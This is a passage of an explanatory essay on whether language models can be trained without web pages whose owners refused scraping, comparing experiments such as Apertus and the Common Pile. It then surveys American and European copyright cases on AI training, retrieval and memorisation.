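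OpenAI was close to right about copyright, but site owners were complaining that their pages were taken against their wishes. Copyright generally protects a blog post as soon as someone writes it, even if the author is happy for everyone to copy it. It also protects Wikipedia's articles, which their authors publish under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. So a developer can use plenty of copyrighted text without taking any of it against the owner's wishes. OpenAI didn't claim to need the pages of people who refused. In the same answer, it pointed out that site owners could block GPTBot, which suggests it could do without their pages.

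A better argument is that a company may be able to get permission for everything and still be unable to afford it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that paying the people who wrote training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. The experiments therefore mostly test what a developer can do without paying, which is to leave out the pages of people who refused or to use only text that its authors have already let everyone use.

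### Leaving out the refused pages

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, compared two models that differed only in their training text. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys each site's robots.txt file as it stands on the day of the visit, so the collection still holds pages from sites that have refused crawlers since. The researchers checked the sites' robots.txt files as of January 2025 and removed everything from sites that refused the main AI crawlers, which was 8% of the tokens. They then trained one model on the full collection and one on the filtered version. Each had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

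Across ten standard tests, the model trained without the refused pages averaged 42.8% and the one trained with them averaged 42.5%. The small advantage comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of choosing between two readings of a sentence, on which the models scored 57.5% and 52.2% and guessing would score 50%. Without Winogrande, the model trained with the refused pages is slightly ahead, at 41.4% to 41.1%. Both differences in the averages are too small to mean much.

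Removing the sites of 1,158 news publishers as well, another 4% of the tokens, gave an average of 42.6%. The model did no worse on questions about politics or changing facts, where newspapers ought to help most, probably because other sites repost so much news. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times page. After filtering, 0.267% still did, and many of these were articles that blogs had republished. The experiment is good evidence that honouring robots.txt lowers a small model's performance very little. It is weaker evidence that the model can do without writing from sites that refused scraping, because some of that writing remained in the data.

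The filtered model was worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to fool it. The clearest loss was in medicine. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion filtered tokens, then on 100 billion more, either filtered or with pages added back from medical sites that refuse scraping, such as WebMD and the journals of the American Medical Association. Adding these pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%.

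### Apertus

A model with 1.5 billion weights is tiny. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a much bigger one that several of the same researchers later helped build. The model, also called Apertus, comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. They applied the refusals that websites had in place in January 2025 to the whole collection, which goes back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

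The table gives average scores, in per cent, after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its model, OLMo 2, but Meta doesn't publish the data for its model, Llama 3.3.

| Type of test | Apertus (70 billion weights) | OLMo 2 (32 billion) | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.4 |
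| Coding and maths | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| Knowledge of different cultures | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 |

Apertus trails Llama 3.3 everywhere, by about 20 points in coding and maths and by 22 in reasoning and following instructions. It does better on languages. Before chatbot training, it scored highest of the 16 models compared on XCOPA, a test of common sense in several languages.

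The missing 8% is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had extra training by reinforcement learning, which is known to improve maths and coding and which they had not yet tried. OLMo 2 also beats Apertus on three of the four rows with fewer than half the weights, so a lot evidently depends on how developers train a model. Training a second Apertus with the refused pages included would measure the effect of the refusals, but nobody has done that at this size.

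All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier. The leading models at the end of 2026 are far stronger, so Apertus is now much further behind the best models than it is in the table.

The Apertus team measured how much a model's scores fall when fine-tuning, the later training on examples of good answers, is strict about licences. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight model on a popular mixture of examples, then again without those whose licences ruled out commercial use or were unclear. They report that the average score on 13 tests fell by 5.8%, from 0.443 to 0.417, but those figures are the scores on one of the tests, which measures social bias. The real averages are 0.466 and 0.435, a fall of 6.7%. Nearly all of the fall comes from two of the tests, both versions of MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The score halved on the version with stricter marking and fell by about a quarter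 on the other. So the model trained on the filtered examples may have learned less about how to set out an answer, which would be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

### Using only openly licensed text

A dataset that leaves out pages whose owners refused scraping still includes pages whose owners never said anything. Kandpal and colleagues set a stricter rule for the Common Pile. It contains only text that is in the public domain, usually because its copyright has expired or never existed, or that has a licence letting anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They gathered 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, old books and Wikipedia. After cleaning the text and removing duplicates, they had 1.8 terabytes.

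They first trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection of text. The model trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8% on seven tests, compared with 37.6% for the best earlier collection of openly licensed text and 43.7% for FineWeb, a much larger collection of ordinary web pages that includes FineWeb-Edu. They then trained two larger models, called Comma, and compared them with others of about the same size on 11 tests.

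| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 54.7% |
| Llama 1 (Meta) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 53.4% |
| Comma | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4% |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek LLM | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 71.3% |

So a developer can match the small models that Meta released in 2023 without using any unlicensed text. The Comma models were particularly good at coding. They did badly on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday activity. The first Comma scored 62.6%, against 76.2% for Llama 1. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found scores on this test depend on training text about hobbies and sports, tutorials and personal blogs, which the Common Pile mostly lacks.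 The gardening club's pruning guide is the kind of page that is missing, because hardly any clubs put a licence on their websites.

However, openly licensed text might fill the medical gap that Fan and colleagues found. The Common Pile includes 3.8 million articles from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical research.

The bigger problem is quantity. The cleaned collection holds roughly 460 billion tokens, at the ratio of about four bytes per token in Kandpal and colleagues' figures. They had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train on 2 trillion tokens. A developer would have to repeat the whole collection 78 times on average to match the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3, and a model learns less from each repetition. The supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but it would have to grow enormously to be enough for a training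 run of that size.

### Which pages did their owners agree to?

Apertus and the Common Pile use different rules for deciding what a developer may take, and a page allowed under one set of rules can be excluded under the other.

| Text | Rule: no refusal in robots.txt | Rule: an open licence |
|---|---|---|
| The gardening club's guide, with no refusal and no licence | Use | Leave out |
| An answer on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | Leave out | Use |
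| A newspaper article reposted on a blog that refuses nobody | Use | Leave out |

Stack Exchange is the most awkward case because its users agree to reuse by publishing their answers under an open licence, but the company that runs it refuses AI crawlers. Fan and colleagues' filter removed its pages because of that refusal. Kandpal and colleagues took the answers for the Common Pile from copies at the Internet Archive, and those answers make up 13.5% of the text that trained the first Comma model. If the point of consent is to protect authors, the Common Pile's approach seems more justified here.

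Even so, an open licence is not quite consent to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues concede that the owner may never have thought about language models, though they note that many licences cover media "now known or hereafter devised". Someone who openly licensed a chemistry tutorial in 2012 wanted other people to copy it, but may feel differently about a company using it to train a chatbot that replaces it. Many of these licences also require anyone who reuses the work to credit the author. That is easy when republishing a tutorial, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer back to the texts that shaped it.

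The developers of Apertus required even less from owners, since they treated silence as permission. They checked the robots.txt files of only the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text, so they may never have read a small club's refusal. They also kept pages when they couldn't find a robots.txt file, and they didn't check terms of service, where many owners state their refusal instead.

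### Copies and second-hand text

A clean collection can also contain mislabelled text, because people sometimes repost copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". To limit it, they left out several well-known collections, checked by hand the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most text, and picked out more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original work. They still expect that some mislicensed text got through.

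Scraped material can also get into a dataset through models trained on it. Kandpal and colleagues excluded collections written by language models because it isn't settled whether anyone can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. But they transcribed 1.1 million YouTube videos with Whisper, a speech recognition program that OpenAI trained on audio it had collected from the internet. This seems a minor problem, since a transcript mostly contains what the speaker said.

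The Apertus team relied much more on other models. Their fine-tuning mixture included nearly 300,000 examples from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They also used a scoring model built on Llama, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, to judge which answers Apertus should learn to prefer. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that the makers of models like these reveal very little about their training data. Very little of any single page whose owner had refused scraping could reach Apertus this way. But anyone who objects to benefiting at all from unwanted scraping would have to object to Apertus too, if less strongly.

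### What refusals do to the political balance

Even if honouring refusals hardly changes a model's test scores, it could change what the model learns about politics. Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, and refusal also varies with political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that the ratings website Media Bias/Fact Check had assessed for political leaning and accuracy. They found that 58.0% of the neutral outlets disallowed GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of the left-leaning ones and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones.

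They also sorted about 15,200 websites by how evenly registered Democrats and Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. Among sites shared fairly evenly, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with about 7% of "hyperpartisan" sites on either side. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the two groups refused Common Crawl's crawler at almost the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0%.

As one would expect, hyperpartisan sites' share of the text in FineWeb rose, from 27.7% in the 2020 release to 31.0% in the 2025 one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals caused this, but a rough calculation suggests that they could have. If all the other text came from balanced sites, every site supplied the same amount, and sites withdrew at the rates for GPTBot, then of every 100 pages, 25.8 of the 27.7 hyperpartisan ones and 58.9 of the 72.3 balanced ones would remain. The hyperpartisan share would then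 be 25.8/84.7, or 30.4%. The close match may be luck, because sites vary hugely in size and much else changed in those five years.

In their discussion, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give much larger increases since 2023, of 54.6% for the hyperpartisan left and 43.5% for the right. These are hard to reconcile with the other result, since a rise of about half would have taken the hyperpartisan share above 40%. The smaller figures are safer to use.

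This study didn't involve training a model, so it's unknown how far a shift of three points would affect a chatbot's answers. Fan and colleagues' tests can't show this either, because a model can get its facts right and still have a political slant. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers correct the balance by sampling more from under-represented sites that remain open. This would restore the proportions but not the missing reporting.

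Refusals also affect some developers more than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti name the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers that refuse most AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's, which they attribute to licensing deals. A developer that honours every refusal and can't afford such deals, like the team behind Apertus, loses more politically centrist text than OpenAI does. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not find a general decline in the quality of training text, and the share of FineWeb that scores as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

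### Would it work for the largest models?

Fan and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger models. Small models retain less of their training data, so leaving something out may make little difference to them, while a larger model might have learned it. The tests were also too easy to show a loss in advanced maths or science. Apertus is much larger, but there is no matching model trained on the pages whose owners refused scraping, so we can't tell how much leaving them out affected it.

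The amount of refused text has also probably grown since their experiment, so a developer who repeated it today would probably lose more than the 8% of January 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, blocked Common Crawl from those same pages. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 8%, because they sampled only the million most visited sites, where refusals are more common.

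There are also reasons for optimism. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so both companies already seem to manage without new pages from sites that refuse them, though they may still have older copies. The Apertus developers deleted such copies, and a leading company could do the same before training its next model. It could also train a smaller model with and without the old copies and publish the difference in performance, which would be better evidence than a statement to a parliamentary committee.

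### A possible model and the models in use

The technical answer depends on how good the model has to be. Developers can train a small model of roughly 2023 quality without unwanted scraping, since Comma reached that level on openly licensed text alone. Apertus, a larger model whose developers honoured refusals in robots.txt, works reasonably well, especially outside English. Nobody has published a test for a model as good as today's best, so neither the companies nor their critics have shown whether building one requires the refused pages.

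This is enough to reject the idea that a language model by its nature requires unwanted scraping, but it doesn't change how anyone built the models people use now. If one of those models learned from the gardening club's guide, the company can't simply delete the guide from the weights. Nor does a person who chats with ChatGPT get a cleaner model because a Swiss university has made one. They would have to switch to it, and accept weaker coding, maths and reasoning in return. (Whether they ought to do so is a moral question.)

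## Deciding whether unlawful copying affects the model: copyright law

The gardening club can't remove its pruning guide from a model's weights, but it could ask a court whether the company was entitled to use the guide. If the company wasn't, the court may also have to decide whether only the copying was unlawful or the model is too.

Copyright gives authors control over copying, which can happen at several points. A crawler makes a copy when it saves the guide. Developers make more when they clean the text and put together a training set. The weights may or may not be another copy. If a chatbot looks up the guide years later, its software copies the page again, and the answer it shows a reader might be a copy too. Courts can reach a different result at each point.

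Judges can also connect collection and use. American judges often consider the finished product when deciding whether the copying behind it was lawful. Judges much less often hold that unlawful copying makes the model unlawful, and the outcome depends mostly on whether the weights contain a copy.

### Fair use and a pirated library

American law lets people copy without permission if the copying is fair use. Judges weigh four factors:

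1. the purpose of the copying, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of standing in for it
2. the kind of work, since fiction gets more protection than factual writing
3. how much of the work the copier took
4. the effect on the market for the original

No formula combines these, so two judges can agree on the facts and still disagree about the result.

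In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over books it had copied while developing Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Later it also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a central library and selected books from it for training.

Judge William Alsup ruled on these acts separately in June 2025. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and found it to be fair use, because its purpose was to produce new text and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also found it fair to scan the purchased books, since Anthropic had only replaced its paper copies with digital ones. He found that keeping the pirated books was not fair, because Anthropic had meant to keep them permanently, including books it might never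 use for training. He doubted that any later fair use could justify pirating books the company could have bought.

This is close to a legal version of the argument Debian's separators made, in which Anthropic did wrong in how it got the books but the training was a different act. But Alsup's reason for approving the training depended on what Claude does for its users. He said the authors would have had a different case if Claude's answers had reproduced their work.

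### The $1.5 billion settlement

Damages for the pirated books could have been ruinous. An American copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving loss. These are at least $750 a work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, that is between about $360 million and $72 billion.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them.

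The list has far fewer than seven million entries because it leaves out duplicates and books not registered in time with the US Copyright Office. Registration also matters to people who run websites, though few small sites register anything. An American gardening club, for example, would have to register its guide before it could sue, and it could claim statutory damages only if it had registered early enough.

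The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw or retrain any model. When it settled, Anthropic said it had not used the pirated books in any released model, although the Associated Press describes them as having been used to train Claude. If Anthropic is right, its released models contained nothing from those files to remove. The settlement is an agreement between the parties, not a ruling that a model trained on pirated books is lawful. It also doesn't license future training or settle claims about what Claude writes.

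### Two judges and the effect on the market

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same federal district, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria found in Meta's favour but disagreed with Alsup on two points that matter here.

Chhabria did not treat the downloading as a separate wrong. He judged it by its purpose, and since he considered training highly transformative, the pirate source did not by itself make the copying unfair. So Meta's conduct in collecting the books took much of its legal character from what Meta did with them. (A separate claim, that Meta had shared the files with others while downloading them, was not part of this ruling.)

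Chhabria also thought the most important question was whether a model could flood the market with competing work. Alsup had dismissed this worry by comparing it to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria replied that one person can use a model to produce far more competing writing, far faster, than any number of pupils. He expected authors to win many such cases, but the authors suing Meta had offered hardly any evidence of lost sales. He said his ruling did not mean Meta's training was lawful.

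The disagreement affects how harms are sorted. Losing readers is a harm of use, but under Chhabria's approach an author could cite that loss to show that the copying was unlawful. The evidence might resemble the studies of Wikipedia's traffic, but those measure the effect of Google's AI Overviews, and an author would have to show that training caused the loss.

### Ross Intelligence and the purpose of the product

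The first American appeals court to rule on AI training gave the product even more weight when it judged the copying. The case involved Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each judgment. Anyone may copy the judgments, but not necessarily the headnotes.

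According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), Ross hired a contractor that worked with a subcontractor to produce about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, graded by how well they answered it. The memo writers based the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. Ross trained its search engine on the memos. The search engine showed users only passages from judgments, never headnotes, and did not generate any text, so Ross was not a generative AI company.

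Ross's own expert identified 2,830 memo questions that closely followed Westlaw's wording. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them copied Westlaw's headnotes, and he decided the case on those headnotes. In 2023 he had mostly refused to decide the case without a jury, but ABA Journal reports that he changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled against Ross.

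Ross argued on appeal that its copying was internal and its outputs did not infringe. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rejected this argument on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes to build a tool that, like the headnotes, helped people find law. Using them to train a model along the way made the use "minimally transformative, at best".

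Ross could have written its questions from about ten million judgments that were free to copy, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker. Earlier cases had allowed programmers to copy software when they needed to make programs work together, but the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". Ross also pointed out how little it had copied. Brinsa gives the share as 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but 2,243 out of 28 million is 0.008%. The court did not think the small share helped Ross, because Ross had not needed any of the headnotes and each one was a complete work.

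Ross's conduct in getting the material also counted slightly against it. It had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after being told that this broke Westlaw's terms. The court said this weighed against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

The ruling's reach depends on how broadly a judge describes a product's purpose. If a chatbot's purpose is to generate new text, that purpose differs from a pruning guide's, and Alsup's reasoning fits. If its purpose is to answer gardeners' questions, the chatbot looks more like Ross. The comparison with Ross is stronger when a company trains a specialised assistant on the leading guides in one field and sells it to their readers. A general chatbot does thousands of other things, and no single guide competes with all of them.

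The point about ease could also matter to language model companies, since the Common Pile shows that a developer can build a modest model from openly licensed text. A company could reply that nobody has built one of today's leading models that way, and a court might accept that as a better reason for copying than Ross had.

Critics think the court went wrong before it reached fair use. Authors Alliance, which had filed a brief supporting Ross, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea, as is plausibly the case for a short statement of a legal rule. Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had asked the wrong question "at every turn" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review,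 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). Until the Supreme Court rules on the issue, judges in California do not have to follow the Third Circuit.

### Europe's exception for text and data mining

European Union law has no general fair use defence. Instead, Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of text and data to produce information such as patterns and trends. Collection is allowed only if the copier has lawful access to the work and the owner has not reserved the right to mine it. For online material, the owner must reserve this right in a suitable way, such as in a machine-readable form. Copiers may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires.

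This makes a refusal far more important than it is in the United States. If the gardening club is in France and its robots.txt file refuses GPTBot, OpenAI probably can't rely on Article 4 to copy the guide for training. In an American court, the refusal would at most be one fact among many in a fair use argument. (The EU's AI Act separately requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these refusals.)

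An owner's refusal can still fail because of how it is expressed. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that publishers whose robots.txt files refused several named AI crawlers had not reserved their rights against a news-monitoring company that the files did not mention. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had copied one of his pictures while assembling a dataset, relying on a ban on automated programs in a photo agency's written terms. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against him in December 2025, partly because software in 2021 could not be expected to understand a ban written in ordinary English. That reasoning may protect less crawling each year, because language models can now read terms of service easily. The court ruled only on the steps before training, as Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains, so it left open whether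 the exception covers training a generative model.

### An opinion that keeps training and retrieval apart

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company runs Hungarian websites that earn money from adverts. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, and Like Company sued over that answer and others.

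Like Company relied on the right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, rather than claiming copyright in the articles. The gardening club could not use that right, because a pruning guide isn't a press publication, so it would have to rely on ordinary copyright.

Before the Court rules, one of its advisers, an Advocate General, gives a non-binding opinion. Szpunar (2026) considers the stages separately in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November.

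He advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He nonetheless concludes that training involves copying protected works, but that the mining exception generally permits this.

Szpunar considers the trained model separately from its training, but this analysis is also in the part of the case he calls hypothetical, where he says some of his views are provisional. If the Court follows his advice, its ruling will not decide whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

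**Retrieval.** Szpunar thinks the Court should answer the questions about live answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly agree to chatbots using them. But the press right covers only the way an article expresses facts, not the facts themselves. The summary in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) gives two ways a chatbot can infringe, which the table applies to a news article.

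| How the chatbot got the article | What its answer does | Szpunar's view |
|---|---|---|
| From a page open to everyone | Reports the facts in its own way | Allowed |
| From a page open to everyone | Follows the article's expression so closely that nobody needs to open the original | Can infringe |
| By getting round a paywall | Reports only the facts | Can infringe, because of how the chatbot got the article |

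On this view, collecting the article and using it can each be unlawful on its own. A fetcher that breaks through a paywall infringes even if its answer is harmless, and a chatbot's answer can infringe even if the page was open and the chatbot followed the site's rules when reading it. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

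Szpunar doubted that Like Company's example would pass his test. Gemini's summary described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and public criticism of the project, but the article mentioned neither. A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres of water, while this one was supposed to hold 1,000. Under his test, a chatbot that invents details is less likely to infringe than one that follows an article closely, although its readers are worse off.

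Szpunar's opinion disappoints people on both sides. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study funded by Google, argued that training is not reproduction because a model records statistical patterns and not protected expression. Szpunar disagrees, though he thinks the exception usually makes training lawful. Guadamuz had also objected to some of Szpunar's questions at the hearing in March. His *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* raised the possibility that the case would end the separate treatment of training and answers, but the opinion mostly preserves it.

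In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 market assumptions in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The central one is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google. If they can't, a right to refuse may be of little use to a publisher that depends on Google for its readers. Schrepel seems to have a point, because Google supplies so much of the web's referral traffic. The judges have begun deliberating but have not yet ruled.

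American courts have not settled whether retrieval is lawful either. The US Copyright Office suggested in its 2025 report on generative AI training that retrieval is less likely than training to be transformative when the chatbot summarises the pages it finds, such as news articles. That November, a federal judge in New York let publishers pursue a claim that the AI company Cohere had infringed their copyright with summaries that were not word for word. The judge found the claim plausible but did not decide whether Cohere had infringed.

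### Does the model contain a copy?

If the weights contain a copy of a protected work, anyone who copies or distributes the model may also be copying that work. Within eight days in November 2025, two European courts took opposite views on whether weights can contain such a copy.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK. That left a claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, like a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but found that the model was not one because its weights do not store or reproduce the pictures. Under this ruling, a company can train a model abroad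 in a way that might be unlawful in the UK and still offer it to British users.

In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. When simply asked for a song's lyrics, ChatGPT produced long passages almost word for word. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in its weights was a reproduction under copyright law (Osborne Clarke, 2025). Showing them to users was a further reproduction. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK*, the court accepted that the text and data mining exception covers AI training in general, but did not extend it to lyrics that remain in the model, because keeping them is not mining.

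The Munich court had strong evidence that the model had memorised song lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a finding that the model gave the memorised tokens probabilities "often close to 100%". Suppose a model generates a 200-token lyric by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting the whole lyric right is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion. At 0.99 the chance is 13%, and at 0.999 it is 82%. A model that reliably produces a lyric must therefore have recorded it very precisely.

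But a model can't hold all the text it was trained on. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. Its 70 billion weights take up about 0.14 terabytes at two bytes each. Even if software could compress the text to a tenth of its size, the weights could hold only about 2% of it.

It makes more sense to ask whether a model contains a particular work than whether models contain copies in general. The London and Munich courts could both be right about their facts. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* still argues that their approaches differed, because the London court concentrated on the data as stored in the model, while the Munich court relied on what simple prompts could extract from it. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich ruling stretches the meaning of reproduction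 and undermines the mining exception by treating accidental memorisation as infringement. The objection has some force when extraction takes great effort, but less when anyone can get the lyrics by asking for them.

The gardening club probably wouldn't benefit from the Munich ruling. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, such as famous lyrics, and the guide may appear only once.

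Where the Munich approach applies, a court could order a company to stop storing a song in its model's weights. A filter can stop a chatbot from printing the song but doesn't remove it from the weights, so the company may have to retrain the model or stop offering it in that country.

| Case | What the decision on training depended on | Could unlawful copying make the model unlawful? |
|---|---|---|
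| *Bartz* (California) | New purpose; no copies in the answers | The judge found the training fair, so the pirated library did not affect the model |
| *Kadrey* (California) | New purpose; no proof of lost sales | Not decided |
| *Ross* (Third Circuit) | The product competed with the source | Not decided; Ross had closed in 2021 |
| *Getty* (London) | Getty dropped the claim | No, because the weights were not a copy |
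| *GEMA* (Munich) | The mining exception, apart from memorised lyrics | Yes, for works the model memorised |
| *Like Company* (Szpunar's opinion) | The mining exception | The Court may not reach the question |

### Claims about collection alone

A site owner can also sue over the crawling itself. Scraping is a separate problem in such a claim, because the claim does not depend on what the company later does with the text. The claim also tends not to affect the model.

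**Breach of the site's terms.** A contract binds only people who agree to it, and a crawler that reads an open page usually hasn't agreed to one. In January 2024 a California judge ruled that Meta's terms did not stop the data broker Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. That May, Judge Alsup dismissed a similar case brought by X, partly because X was trying to use its terms to control the copying of its users' posts, which is a matter for copyright law. LinkedIn had more success in 2022 against hiQ, which had accepted its terms before scraping its members' profiles. European law sometimes gives contracts more weight. In a 2015 dispute between the airline Ryanair and a price-comparison site, the Court of Justice held that a company may restrict scraping by contract even if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects its data.

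So a site that requires visitors to create an account has a much better claim than one with a notice at the bottom of each page. The gardening club could require accounts, but that would put off readers.

American law lets owners sue over interference with their property under an old doctrine called trespass to chattels. In 2000 eBay used it to stop Bidder's Edge, an auction-comparison site that was sending about 100,000 requests a day, at most 1.53% of eBay's total. The judge feared that others would do the same if he allowed it. California's Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2003, in a case about mass emails to Intel's staff. It held that the owner must show real harm to the computer system or its use.

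If a crawler overwhelms the club's server and readers can't load the site, the club has a plausible claim, because an outage is the kind of harm the court had in mind. The club probably has no claim if the crawler copies the same catalogue too slowly for anyone to notice, even if the club's robots.txt refuses the crawler. Proving who sent the requests is harder.

American law also forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, which normally includes a password or paywall. Some appeals courts allow a claim for bypassing even if the copying that follows would be lawful, so it comes closest to a claim about collection only.

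Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology websites, argued that OpenAI had bypassed such a measure by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, the federal judge in New York handling the combined copyright cases against OpenAI, rejected this claim. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not physically stop anyone.

The answer might differ when software enforces robots.txt. In 2007 a Pennsylvania court treated the file as a technical measure in a case about the Internet Archive, because the Archive's own system read it and withheld the pages. The Archive's software was the barrier, and robots.txt only specified which pages to withhold. A site that wants this protection would therefore do better to have its server refuse crawlers. Puzzles like Anubis and blocks on particular addresses fall somewhere in between, and a court would have to consider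 how well each controls access.

A refusal in robots.txt can have legal effect in Europe even though it doesn't block crawlers. Article 4 requires only a machine-readable reservation, so a crawler that ignores one may lose the mining exception. The gardening club's four-line file could therefore make copying unlawful in Paris but have little effect on a claim in New York.

### Lawful and right

A company can win all these cases and still have treated the club badly. A judge who finds that training on the guide was fair use decides only that the club had no legal right to prevent it, not whether the company should have asked or whether the club's members have reason to avoid the company's chatbot. Unlawful copying is also not always wrong, since an archive might have to bypass a paywall to preserve a story that its publisher wants to suppress.

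Szpunar similarly writes at the start of his opinion that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's implications. People who object that nobody asked their permission would need an argument about consent even if every court had ruled in their favour.

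## Deciding whether unlawful data use affects the model: data protection law

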